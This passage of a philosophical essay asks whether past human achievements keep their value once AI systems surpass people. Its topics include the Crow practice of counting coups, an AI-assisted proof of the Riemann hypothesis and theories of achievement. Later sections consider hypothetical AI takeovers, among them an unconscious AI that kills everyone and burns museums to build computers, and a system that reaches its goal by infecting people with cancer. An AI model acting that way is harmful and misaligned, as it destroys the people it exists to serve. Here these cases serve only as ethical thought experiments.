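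When he came home, the elders asked about his war deeds and told him he had completed all four. He said he had never thought about it. He recalled in American Indian magazine's *The Art of Capturing Horses* that they gave him credit for the horses "just like it was done in the old days". At 98, he told the National WWII Museum in an interview about a different hand-to-hand fight, against a German who had come out under a white flag to challenge an American to single combat. The accounts agree that the elders honoured him.

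This is direct evidence against the strongest version of Lear's claim. Some sixty years after the buffalo had gone, the elders, who were best placed to judge, accepted Medicine Crow's deeds as counting coup. Lear could reply that they had stretched the concept. The Germans were not competing for Crow hunting grounds, army officers rather than retired chiefs had put Medicine Crow in charge, and the horses were not tied to anyone's arm. But the elders still had standards, even after decades without a war to which they could apply them. Medicine Crow's nephew, Carson Walks Over Ice, captured two elephants while fighting in Vietnam and thought they should have counted for something, but the elders disagreed.

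Outsiders also honoured Medicine Crow with the American Bronze Star, the French Légion d'Honneur and the Presidential Medal of Freedom, according to USC Dornsife's *The war chief who became a peace chief*. But these awards did not make him a war chief. Only the Crow had the standing to judge that, and Barack Obama was repeating their judgement when he spoke of the four deeds at the White House in 2009. The Crow could make that judgement even though they did not fully govern themselves and had no say in how the war was fought. It was enough that some of them still knew the standards and cared about them, and that others trusted them to apply the standards.

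It is less clear whether the elders made the capture of the horses a coup or recognized that it already was one. Their refusal of the elephants suggests that they were applying a rule, in which case the capture was a coup from the morning he rode away. But even if a coup needs the elders' approval, the warriors of the 1860s already had it, and they did not lose it when the old way of life ended, just as graduates keep their degrees when their university closes.

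The Crow have since used the word "coup" more freely. In 2020 the Field Museum in Chicago opened an exhibition on Crow women and warriors, its first with a Crow curator, Nina Sanders. She had struggled for a year over how to design it and who would make the decisions. At a celebration for the exhibition, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear, who was there, believed the concept was coming back to life in a form Plenty Coups could never have imagined. The leader may have been speaking figuratively, but the remark was high praise only because the Crow still admired the original coups.

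## Mathematics in 2026: AI systems finish problems that humans began

The Crow could no longer count coups in the old way, but they kept the authority to judge what a coup was. Mathematicians, by contrast, still run their departments, journals and prizes, and people can still switch off the AI systems that do a growing share of the proving. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. People had worked on the problem since 1859. If their work lost value when a machine took the last steps, it was not because humans had lost control.

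### What the hypothesis says and who worked on it

A prime number, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7, is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many there are below any given number. Below one million there are 78,498, and Gauss's method gives about 78,627, as Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. Bernhard Riemann took up the subject in a ten-page paper, the only one he wrote on number theory. He studied the zeta function,

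ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which also equals a product with one factor for each prime. The sum settles on a value only when s is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to the complex numbers, which form a plane instead of a line. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann thought that all its other zeros lie on a single vertical line in the plane, as The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* explains. This is the Riemann hypothesis, and the line consists of the points whose real part is ½.

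The positions of the zeros determine how far Gauss's estimate can go wrong. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimated number of primes below x is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for every x of at least 2,657. For x = 1,000,000, this limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

Riemann wrote that he had set aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently ruled out zeros with real part 1, which proved that the relative error in Gauss's estimate shrinks to zero as numbers grow. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive proportion of them do. Brian Conrey raised the proven proportion to two fifths in 1989, and by 2026 it stood at 41.6 per cent. In August Anthropic reported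 that Claude, which had been asked to prove the whole hypothesis, had raised the proportion to 67.2 per cent by building on decades of human research.

### What Alpöge and Claude did

After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told a Turkish television channel that his dream was to solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that he had led the way to the right setting, but that Claude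 "far outpaced me near the finish line". He added in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Outside mathematicians divided the credit differently. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes press coverage in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that Conrey doubted any human had been close to finding this proof, though he expected simpler proofs to exist.

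The proof was too long for anyone to check by reading. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the axioms of logic. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Two of the checkers used on the proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

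A checker can't verify that the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to confirm that. The day after the release, the Lean community and the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, its library of formalised mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. One team later compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000.

Humans made the decisions throughout. Alpöge chose the problem, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to announce the result, and waited until after the company's stock market debut. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, will decide who gets the money.

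### Whose achievement the proof is

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes a product. For her, a process is difficult if it takes intense effort, and competence requires people to understand well enough how their actions bring about the product. A climber who gets lost in fog and reaches an unclimbed summit while looking for the way down has made a great effort, but her first ascent isn't an achievement in Bradford's sense.

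Hurka's "Games and the Good" (2006) explains difficulty by complexity instead. Reaching a goal is worth more if it requires reaching many smaller goals and fitting them together correctly. Getting a ball into a hole is a trivial goal, but Hurka thinks playing golf well is worthwhile because it is hard. On both accounts, much of an achievement's value comes from the process of achieving it, so solving even a pointless puzzle can be an achievement.

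Riemann produced a conjecture and a formula that connects the zeros of the zeta function to the primes. Notes that Carl Ludwig Siegel published in 1932 show that Riemann had calculated several zeros by hand, so his conjecture was more than a lucky guess. His achievement was posing the problem, and it would have been an achievement even if the hypothesis had remained open forever. He has no claim to the proof, which he barely attempted.

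Hardy and Selberg each proved a complete theorem, though neither proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hardy set out to show that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line and did so, with great effort and a full understanding of his argument. Later work doesn't affect whether their theorems meet Bradford's test or Hurka's.

Alpöge's case is mixed. He saw that Stepanov's proof could be a starting point and found a replacement for the missing technique. Both steps were difficult, and he understood what he was doing. He fails Bradford's test of competence for the later parts because he did not understand them when he released them. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called publishing a proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous". Alpöge intends to master the argument and write it up properly, which would also be an achievement, but a different one from finding it.

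Whether Claude achieved anything depends on the theory of achievement. On Hurka's theory, its work could count as very difficult because the proof contains so many smaller results, if an AI system can have goals at all. Bradford's theory requires effort, and a long computation is not obviously an effort. If Claude made no effort, then on Bradford's theory its part of the proof is nobody's achievement.

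John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this an achievement gap. "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021) starts from the responsibility gap, in which an AI system does harm and no human seems to deserve the blame. In an achievement gap, something good happens and no human has done enough to deserve the credit. Danaher and Nyholm think work becomes less meaningful as such gaps spread. For example, a doctor who only reads out a machine's correct diagnosis has helped the patient without achieving much. But the gap covers only what the machine did, so the doctor's earlier diagnoses are still her own achievements, and Hardy's theorem is still his.

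### Whether the last step changes the worth of the earlier ones

The proof did change how useful older results are, and it made some of them less useful. If all the zeros lie on the line, then infinitely many do, and so do more than two fifths. Nobody now needs Hardy's or Conrey's theorem for its conclusion, though the methods in their proofs may still have uses.

Theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …" became more useful. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and proved that it always works if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge and Claude's proof covers that generalised form, so Miller's result no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Three Indian computer scientists had already found a fast test in 2002 that needs no such assumption. Stepanov's proof also became more important, as Tycho Brahe's records did after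 Kepler used them.

A human proof would have changed the usefulness of earlier results in the same way, and one mathematician was working on such a proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost twelve years, without using AI, on a proof for a still wider family of functions, and had planned to work on it for another year. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it, and on page 522 Masullo had left a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. If he had finished a correct proof in 2025, Hardy's theorem would have become just as redundant and Miller's test just as certain.

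Whether a person or a machine finishes a problem might matter to the hopes of earlier mathematicians. David Hilbert said that if he woke up after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether the Riemann hypothesis had been proven. A machine can answer that question as well as a person can. Mathematicians who hoped that people would understand the primes better have so far gotten less of what they wanted. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said on a podcast in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

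It is too early to know how much new mathematics people will get from this proof. In October OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in that proof, but the proof of the full hypothesis struck him at first glance as completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. If nobody ever understands it, a century and a half of work will have led to an answer without the insight people wanted. That would be disappointing in the same way as an unreadable proof by a human.

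Some people will still feel that the history is worse with a machine at the end of it, as if a motorcyclist had ridden the last leg of a relay race. On Moore's account of organic unities, the race as a whole could be spoiled even though every earlier runner ran as well as before. But the comparison somewhat understates the human contribution to the proof, because Alpöge steered it, Claude learned from mathematics that humans had written, and the Lean files build on Mathlib, which hundreds of volunteers assembled.

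Machines can also make an old feat look easy. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls the sad case of William Shanks. Shanks spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000. By the 1940s a machine could produce that table in a day. The table was no longer useful, but making it had been no less difficult for Shanks, who had no such machine. He also published π to 707 digits in 1873, all calculated by hand, but he made a mistake around the 527th digit, so the rest were wrong. The discovery of that mistake corrected people's opinion of his achievement but did not diminish the achievement itself, because the digits were already wrong when he published them.

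### Whether worthwhile discoveries can run out

Lederman is more worried about what will be left for people to do. In the simplest form of the pessimist's argument, he writes, worthwhile discoveries are scarce because a territory that someone has seen "can't be seen first again". Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had beaten him by a month. On this argument, if AI systems make every worthwhile discovery first, nobody will be able to live a life of discovery, and if discovery is valuable in its own right, humanity will permanently lose something valuable.

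Amodei responds to this kind of fear by suggesting that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life without hunting as meaningless and a well-fed technological society as purposeless. People in that society do not see their lives that way, so perhaps our descendants will not miss our work either.

Lederman largely accepts this as a prediction about our descendants. He now thinks that being first is not what matters. If historians learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because it was Fleming's discovery that relieved human suffering. Lederman also thinks that a world in which nobody needs to work could be better than ours overall. He disagrees with the optimists about grief. In Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife grew up, the local dialects have words for every stage of preparing chestnuts,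 which people there once depended on for food. The young no longer speak the dialects. Even the old do not want to return to a time when meals were uncertain, but they have still lost something, and Lederman thinks it reasonable to grieve for it. He expects to feel the same about research, because he grew up believing that "the prize goes for priority".

The penicillin example is less persuasive for pure mathematics, because Hardy's theorem, unlike penicillin, did not cure anyone. But if the alien had proved that theorem too, Hardy would still have found it for himself, with the same effort and understanding. By Bradford's test he would have achieved just as much, and would lose only the credit for proving it first.

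Later discoverers cannot take that priority away, just as later runners could not take away Bannister's. AI systems can be first to the discoveries that remain, but not to those that people have already made, so Lederman's argument is a problem for future mathematicians but not for Riemann. If humans stopped making discoveries altogether, the existing ones would be like a rare stamp that the post office has stopped printing. Anyone who thinks that rarity adds to a thing's final value should then expect these discoveries to become more valuable.

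Chess and Go offer some evidence about what happens to a demanding activity after machines surpass people at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular. Players still study the games Kasparov won before that match, although a phone could now beat everyone who played in them. In Go, professionals in Korea, China and Japan still compete for titles. But Lee Sedol, who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

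These games are an imperfect guide to mathematics. Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, objected that spectators at a high jump want to see a person jump, whereas in intellectual work people mostly want the product. Lederman answered that what we value in such work could change. Another difference is that two friends can always start a new game of chess, however many games computers have played, but once the Riemann hypothesis is proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it. A mathematician can still work out a known theorem without looking at the proof, and Hurka's theory would count this as worthwhile because it is difficult. She would be doing mathematics and not just reading about it, though she would not be adding anything new.

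Many mathematicians already give other reasons for their work. At a congress in Philadelphia in July, a reporter interviewed more than twenty of them for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about their own research, at least in the near future. Even some who expected AI systems to surpass them at every mathematical task denied that mathematics would then be "solved", because solving open problems is only one of its aims. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medalist, fears that mathematicians could lose direct experience of mathematical understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). If that happened, mathematicians would find it harder to act on the reasons given in Philadelphia.

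### What young mathematicians expect

Early-career mathematicians are more pessimistic. Three mathematics students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, about 70 per cent said their chances of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9 per cent said they had risen. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that about 76 per cent expected permanent university posts to become harder to get, and 69 per cent feared that research funding would move from universities to private AI companies.

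The survey was an online form, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. It closed soon after OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, more than a month before the Riemann proof, so opinions may have changed since.

The career questions measure what young mathematicians expect to happen to them. Someone can expect never to find a post and still think that Selberg's theorem is as fine as it was in 1942. Other answers are more relevant to the question of value. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that about 76 per cent said AI had made them less motivated to work on hard problems, and that one student found it difficult to concentrate on research because no individual's work seemed likely to mean much in future. This resembles the discouragement that Scheffler predicted for an infertile world, although here plenty of people will come after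 the students. Like most of his examples, it concerns work not yet done.

About the same proportion said they would not be happy if an AI system solved a problem they had spent months or years on. They would have the answer and could study the proof if it was short enough to read, but most of them evidently wanted to find the answer themselves.

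## An AI that keeps no records and appreciates nothing: is art valuable with no one to see it?

The young mathematicians in that survey disliked the thought of a machine finding the answer before them, but they would still be there to read it. Suppose instead that an AI system far more capable than any person, but with no conscious experiences, kills everyone so that it can build more computers. It burns the world's libraries for fuel and strips the museums for wood and metal. It also burns *View of Delft*, the townscape that Johannes Vermeer painted in about 1660. The AI system keeps no catalogue of what humans made, since that knowledge would not help it build computers. The writer Scott Alexander tells a pessimistic story along these lines.

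In another version, the AI has no use for old paper and canvas. It kills everyone but leaves the museums alone, and its machines happen to keep them dry. Ten thousand years later, *View of Delft* still hangs in the Mauritshuis in The Hague, and nobody has looked at it since humans died out. Benjamin feared an enemy who would wrong the dead by controlling how they are remembered, but here nobody would be left to remember them or to believe a lie about them.

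Humanity is dead in both versions, so comparing them shows how much worse the burning makes things. If it makes things much worse, artworks matter even without valuers (beings who can care about something for its own sake). If it makes no difference, everything good about the museums ended with the last visitor. The comparison works only if we assume that no visitors will ever come again. Otherwise the intact museums might be better only because some later creature could evolve and enjoy them.

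### Moore's two worlds

Henry Sidgwick, who taught Moore at Cambridge, thought that beauty nobody could ever see was not worth producing. Moore quotes him at length in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Sidgwick knew that people devote themselves to making beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, just as they can care more about the growth of knowledge than about who will possess it. But he expected people who considered the alternatives clearly to agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only if they make human lives happier or more excellent. He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists independently of any mind.

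Moore answered by imagining two worlds. One contains whatever you most admire on Earth, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, combined so that nothing jars. The other is "simply one heap of filth". No one has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we ought to produce it rather than the other if we could do nothing better. He granted that it would be better still with people there to enjoy it. But he argued that if its beauty has value when nobody is there, then when people do enjoy it, the beauty is still part of what is good and not only a means to their enjoyment.

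Readers of this experiment have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and picturing a sunset is already a way of enjoying it. Moore even describes the ugly world as full of what is most disgusting "to us", although none of us could ever be there to be disgusted. Someone who prefers the beautiful world may only prefer one mental picture to another, and Moore gives no way to rule this out.

Moore's example of the two worlds also suits some arts better than others. A painting or a cathedral has its colours and proportions whether or not anyone is looking. A novel is only marks on paper until somebody reads it, and once no orchestra is left, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony survives only as printed notes and silent recordings. So even if Moore was right about the two worlds, his argument supports preserving museums more strongly than it supports preserving libraries.

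Moore soon conceded most of the point. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he wrote that the mere existence of beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* counts his original claim among the most contested in the book. By 1912 he was inclined to think that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. Lamb's *The Last Man* (2018) quotes a 1942 reply to critics in which Moore held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

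With the same invented numbers as before, a viewer's bare awareness is worth 1 and the experience of seeing a painting is worth 20. On Moore's 1903 view, the painting is also worth 1 by itself, so the viewer's death reduces the total from 20 to 1, and burning the painting afterwards reduces it to 0. On his 1942 view, the painting is worth nothing by itself, so the viewer's death already reduces the total to 0 and the fire makes no difference. If the painting burns while the viewer is alive, the total falls from 20 to 1 on either view, because only the bare awareness is left. So burning a Vermeer today would be a great loss, but burning it after everyone had died would be a small loss on the 1903 view and no loss on the 1942 view.

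### The last person and the painting

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) imagined the last man to survive the collapse of the world system. This man tries to kill every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley used the example to challenge the principle, which he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man breaks neither condition, yet Routley thought the man acted wrongly. Lamb points out that this first version of the argument did not mention intrinsic value. It was meant to show only that this principle was too permissive.

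Philosophers soon discussed works of art in the same way. H. J. McCloskey had already done so in 1965, when he mentioned in passing that the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting. He denied that this duty would be owed *to* the painting, since a duty can concern a thing without being owed to it. The Conversation's *The moral value of wilderness* similarly claims that we would call the last people vandals if they destroyed the contents of the world's great museums, even though nobody would be left to miss the art.

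The word "vandal" describes a person. If the last woman alive walked into the Mauritshuis and slashed *View of Delft* because she enjoys ruining things, we may condemn her for her spite, whatever the painting is worth. She would be just as spiteful if the curators had replaced the original with a copy without her knowing.

Suppose instead that the heating fails in January and she burns the painting to survive the night. It would be harsh to call her a vandal, though she destroys the painting just as completely. This suggests that much of our indignation at the slashing was about her character. But it does not show that the unseen painting was worthless, since we may excuse her only because her survival was worth more.

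Routley had foreseen the worry about motives. He also imagined a large last generation, made infertile by radiation, who kill the wild animals humanely, farm all the arable land and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep busy so that they worry less about their coming extinction. Routley insisted that they behave badly even if they act for the best of reasons. Lamb thinks this example, unlike that of the last man, lets us ask whether the value of the forests outweighs their temporary usefulness to the last people.

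To learn whether the painting matters, we need a case in which nobody behaves badly or gains anything from its destruction. Routley's colleague Stanley Benn supplied one in 1974. Suppose that all humans, and any other persons there may be, are certain to die next Christmas Day. Benn thought that anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were going to perish at the same moment. This case has no vandal to blame, and it resembles the case of the unconscious AI, which burns paintings without spite.

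Benn admitted that he could not prove his point, and Lamb doubts that many people share the intuition. Don Mannison, another early critic, asked what anyone could say to people who did not share it, since a survey of reactions would not show which reaction was right. He held that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". The regret is also something living people feel now about a painting they love, so it is open to the same doubt as the preference for Moore's beautiful world. It gives some support to the idea that an unseen Vermeer has value, but much less than our anger at the vandal first seems to.

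Routley briefly suggested another explanation, which does not require unseen things to be valuable for their own sake. Perhaps we should not do what would harm other people if they were there. Burning *View of Delft* would then be wrong because it would deprive people of the painting if they were there to see it. Routley called this suggestion "none too adequate", understandably, since the fire would deprive nobody if nobody were ever going to visit the museum.

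### The canvas, the work and the looking

People who value *View of Delft* may value the canvas itself, Vermeer's work on it, or the experiences viewers have had in front of it. Marcel Proust wrote in 1921 that ever since he saw it in The Hague, he had known he had seen the most beautiful painting in the world. An AI takeover would affect the canvas, the work and the experiences differently.

| What people value | If the AI burns the museums | If the museums stand empty |
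|---|---|---|
| The canvas | It no longer exists | It keeps any value it has unseen |
| Vermeer's work on it | As skilful as before | As skilful as before |
| Experiences people have already had | As good as before | As good as before |
| Experiences people would have had | They never happen | They never happen |

Philosophers disagree about how much the work of painting was worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore saw no separate value in creating beauty, as opposed to contemplating it. He could praise Vermeer for understanding and loving the beauty of the scene, but not for making the painting. On Bradford's and Hurka's accounts of achievement, the difficulty of the painting and Vermeer's competence in handling it are valuable too. All of these were complete when he finished the painting.

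Vermeer's aims could also matter, as those of Portmore's Dr Smith did. If he wanted people to look at the painting for as long as the world lasted, the AI would defeat that aim whether it burned the painting or left it hanging in an empty room. The loss would be greater for a painter who finished her best canvas the night before the AI killed everyone. Her work would be as skilful as his, but nobody else would ever see it.

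Moore's retreat should therefore console anyone worried about the past. The more art's value lies in experience, the less value the AI can destroy by destroying an unseen painting. More of the value then lies in experiences that people have already had, such as Proust's.

### Whether unconscious activity could carry value on

The AI in these examples does nothing with human culture. A different system might continue it by proving theorems, writing novels and painting townscapes, without having any experiences. If such activity could be valuable, some of what made art and science worthwhile could survive the death of the last viewer.

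Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how a society might reach this condition without any catastrophe. Some people copy their minds into computers. To compete with one another, the copies outsource their mental work to separate specialised programs, including arithmetic, putting thoughts into words and eventually making personal decisions. More efficient competitors drive out the copies that insist on doing these things for themselves. The result may be a wealthy and technologically brilliant economy that contains no conscious beings. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, and he later compared it to a Disneyland with no children.

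He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He considers this future a catastrophe because the machines are not conscious, so there would be "nobody there to benefit" from their wealth. He compares them to corporations and states, which are highly complex, but which we value only for what they do for people and close down without guilt when they do nothing for anyone.

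This comparison makes a good case that an uninhabited society would contain no welfare. Bostrom also calls such a world valueless, which is a stronger claim because it assumes that Sidgwick was right about unseen beauty. Moore, given his views in 1903, would have asked whether the society was beautiful. But even he could not have found much value in its beauty, because he thought beauty was worth little without anyone to appreciate it.

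Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more hopeful. They propose artificial successors as a last resort if climate change or an incurable virus is about to wipe out humanity. Humanoid robots would observe particular people and learn to reproduce their knowledge, tastes and affections, much as the robot Klara studies a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Because people would never agree on which human traits to pass on, an algorithm would choose them. The robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça hold that sentient beings are the primary source of value in the universe and accept that much of this value would be lost, but they think an Earth with such robots would keep part of its value.

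Lavazza and Vilaça give several reasons. Unconscious machines could go on extending knowledge, perhaps better than people do. They could behave well towards one another even without moral motives, as Klara does when she gives up a component she needs in the hope of saving Josie. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until conscious beings appeared again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots might have an intermediate kind of value, more than instrumental but not intrinsic.

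The argument about restarting life is the most convincing because it does not require unconscious activity to be valuable in itself. If the robots kept *View of Delft* safe until new creatures evolved who could love it, the millions of years in between would be like a museum's long closure for repairs. But the robots would then be valuable for what they led to.

Lavazza and Vilaça say that the robots' intermediate value would derive from their continuity with human beings. On one reading, this makes the robots like Lincoln's pen, which Kagan thinks is valuable for its own sake because of its history. That position is coherent, but it is open to Tucker's objection that such value is only sentimental. If he is right, the robots would lose this value when the last person who cared about humanity died, which is when Lavazza and Vilaça need the robots to have it.

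In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary published in the same year, Alexandre Erler challenges the proposal. He grants that if beliefs, desires and memories can exist without any experience, a person might survive as an unconscious robot psychologically continuous with them. This survival might be good for the person if knowledge, excellence and the satisfaction of desires are good for people whether or not they feel anything. But Erler finds these assumptions disputable, and he doubts that such goods would be worth much with no experience at all.

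To show why, Erler asks how many of us would choose to live longer if we had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, completely unaware of what we were doing. We might then acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano superbly, or finish an ambitious novel that death would otherwise have interrupted. But no one, including us, would ever consciously read the novel. Erler thinks few people would want this.

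The condition that nobody will read the novel matters a great deal. A novelist with a fatal illness might gladly accept a year of sleepwalking if her book would then reach a million readers. She would get nothing from the year, but her readers would benefit. Her choice would be evidence that unconscious work can be very useful to conscious people, as Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be, whether or not Claude is conscious. It would not show that the work has value when there are no conscious people.

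A defender of Lavazza and Vilaça could object that the sleepwalker example shows only what we want for ourselves. Someone might see no benefit to herself in the extra years and still think it slightly better for the novel to be finished than to stop at chapter nine. Erler's other example answers this objection because it isn't about anyone's own survival. He imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human, with counterparts in science, ethics and culture. They all keep advancing their fields, but no conscious observer ever notices. Erler doubts that such a world would have much value.

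In *The Ideal*, Moore argues that appreciating a beautiful thing requires both awareness of its beautiful qualities and a fitting emotion towards them. Someone who heard every note of Beethoven's Fifth without noticing how the notes were related would miss its beauty, and someone who noticed its beauty but felt nothing would not deserve the highest praise. An unconscious system could register every interval in the symphony and predict how any human audience would have responded, but it would have no emotion and, in Moore's sense, no awareness.

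The AlphaZeros would not add much to the value of past achievements either. Suppose they used Hardy's theorem to prove a thousand new ones. His theorem would then have more consequences than it has today, but its instrumental value depends on the value of those consequences. If nobody ever understood the new theorems or benefited from them, it is hard to see how his theorem would have been more useful than if the AI had burned his papers.

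Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that wiped out humanity might count as our successor, since humans created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but went on to have both good and bad descendants. Erler doubts that this applies to the standard scenarios, in which an unconscious system pursues a human-given goal in an unintended way, for instance by infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure faster. People would have built such a system as a tool, without meaning to give it the qualities of a worthy heir.

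All of these arguments assume that we know which systems are conscious. One proposed test for machine consciousness asks a system about ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass it, so passing would prove little. Consciousness also may not be what matters. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has considered whether an autonomous AI could matter morally without it. Qureshi and Wiblin report that he suspects, but is not sure, that genuine autonomy needs consciousness, because experience may be what justifies a rational agent's beliefs.

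### Whether a superintelligence would make art

In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, an essay for a Slovenian arts festival in 2023, Chakrabarti asks whether the AI systems that replaced us would make any art if they were free to do whatever they liked. He suggests that a world without people might lack worth because it would contain neither beautiful works nor anyone to appreciate them, and wonders whether a superintelligence could supply both.

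Many of the reasons humans make art would not apply to such an AI. Chakrabarti mentions theories that art helped our ancestors attract mates, hold groups together and pass on their culture. A superintelligence would presumably not reproduce sexually or spend years bringing up its young. Art may also be largely a means of communication, but a single mind running the whole planet might have nobody to communicate with. Several such minds could communicate more clearly by reading one another's source code than by making art.

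Bostrom had raised a similar doubt about display. A peacock's tail is evidence of health because a sick bird could not grow one, and some human art and ceremony may have begun as signals of the same kind. But lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's expensive watch. Advanced minds might hire auditors to inspect one another directly, and would then have no need to show off. Even if they did, the results might not be worth having, and Bostrom asks whether their displays would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

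Chakrabarti also gives reasons why a superintelligence might make art. It might expect to meet aliens and want something to offer them. It might have some equivalent of a drive for pleasure and create things only to satisfy it. It might also simulate the civilisation that built it, much as people visit a museum. He is extremely uncertain, but he suspects that the human fondness for making useless things could well carry over to a superintelligence.

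Unlike a system that burned the libraries for fuel, a superintelligence that simulated humans would have a reason to keep them, because it would need the records. But it might study *View of Delft* only as evidence about seventeenth-century Dutch people, as a geologist studies a core of rock. If it painted townscapes of its own without being conscious, there would be more paintings but still no one to appreciate them.

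## AI systems as heirs: does it matter who carries human projects on?

Suppose the machine painting townscapes after our extinction is conscious after all. It has studied *View of Delft* for years, loves the picture, and wants to learn to do what Vermeer did. Others of its kind extend number theory and argue about Aristotle. Human works have an audience again, and human projects have someone to continue them. Something is still missing only if it matters that the heirs are not human.

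### Danaher's argument

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such offspring could do as much for the meaning of our lives as human descendants can, and perhaps more. He begins with an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data builds a daughter, Lal. Danaher thinks we should wish to become more like Data, although the writers want viewers to sympathise with Data's wish to become more human.

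By artificial offspring he means beings that humans make, directly or through other machines, and that have a particular mix of qualities. They perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but they do not share our biological frailties. They need not grow up or have parents. His argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife, the continued existence of others after our own deaths, is an important source of meaning in our present lives.
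2. We have reason to pursue projects that help to secure whatever gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
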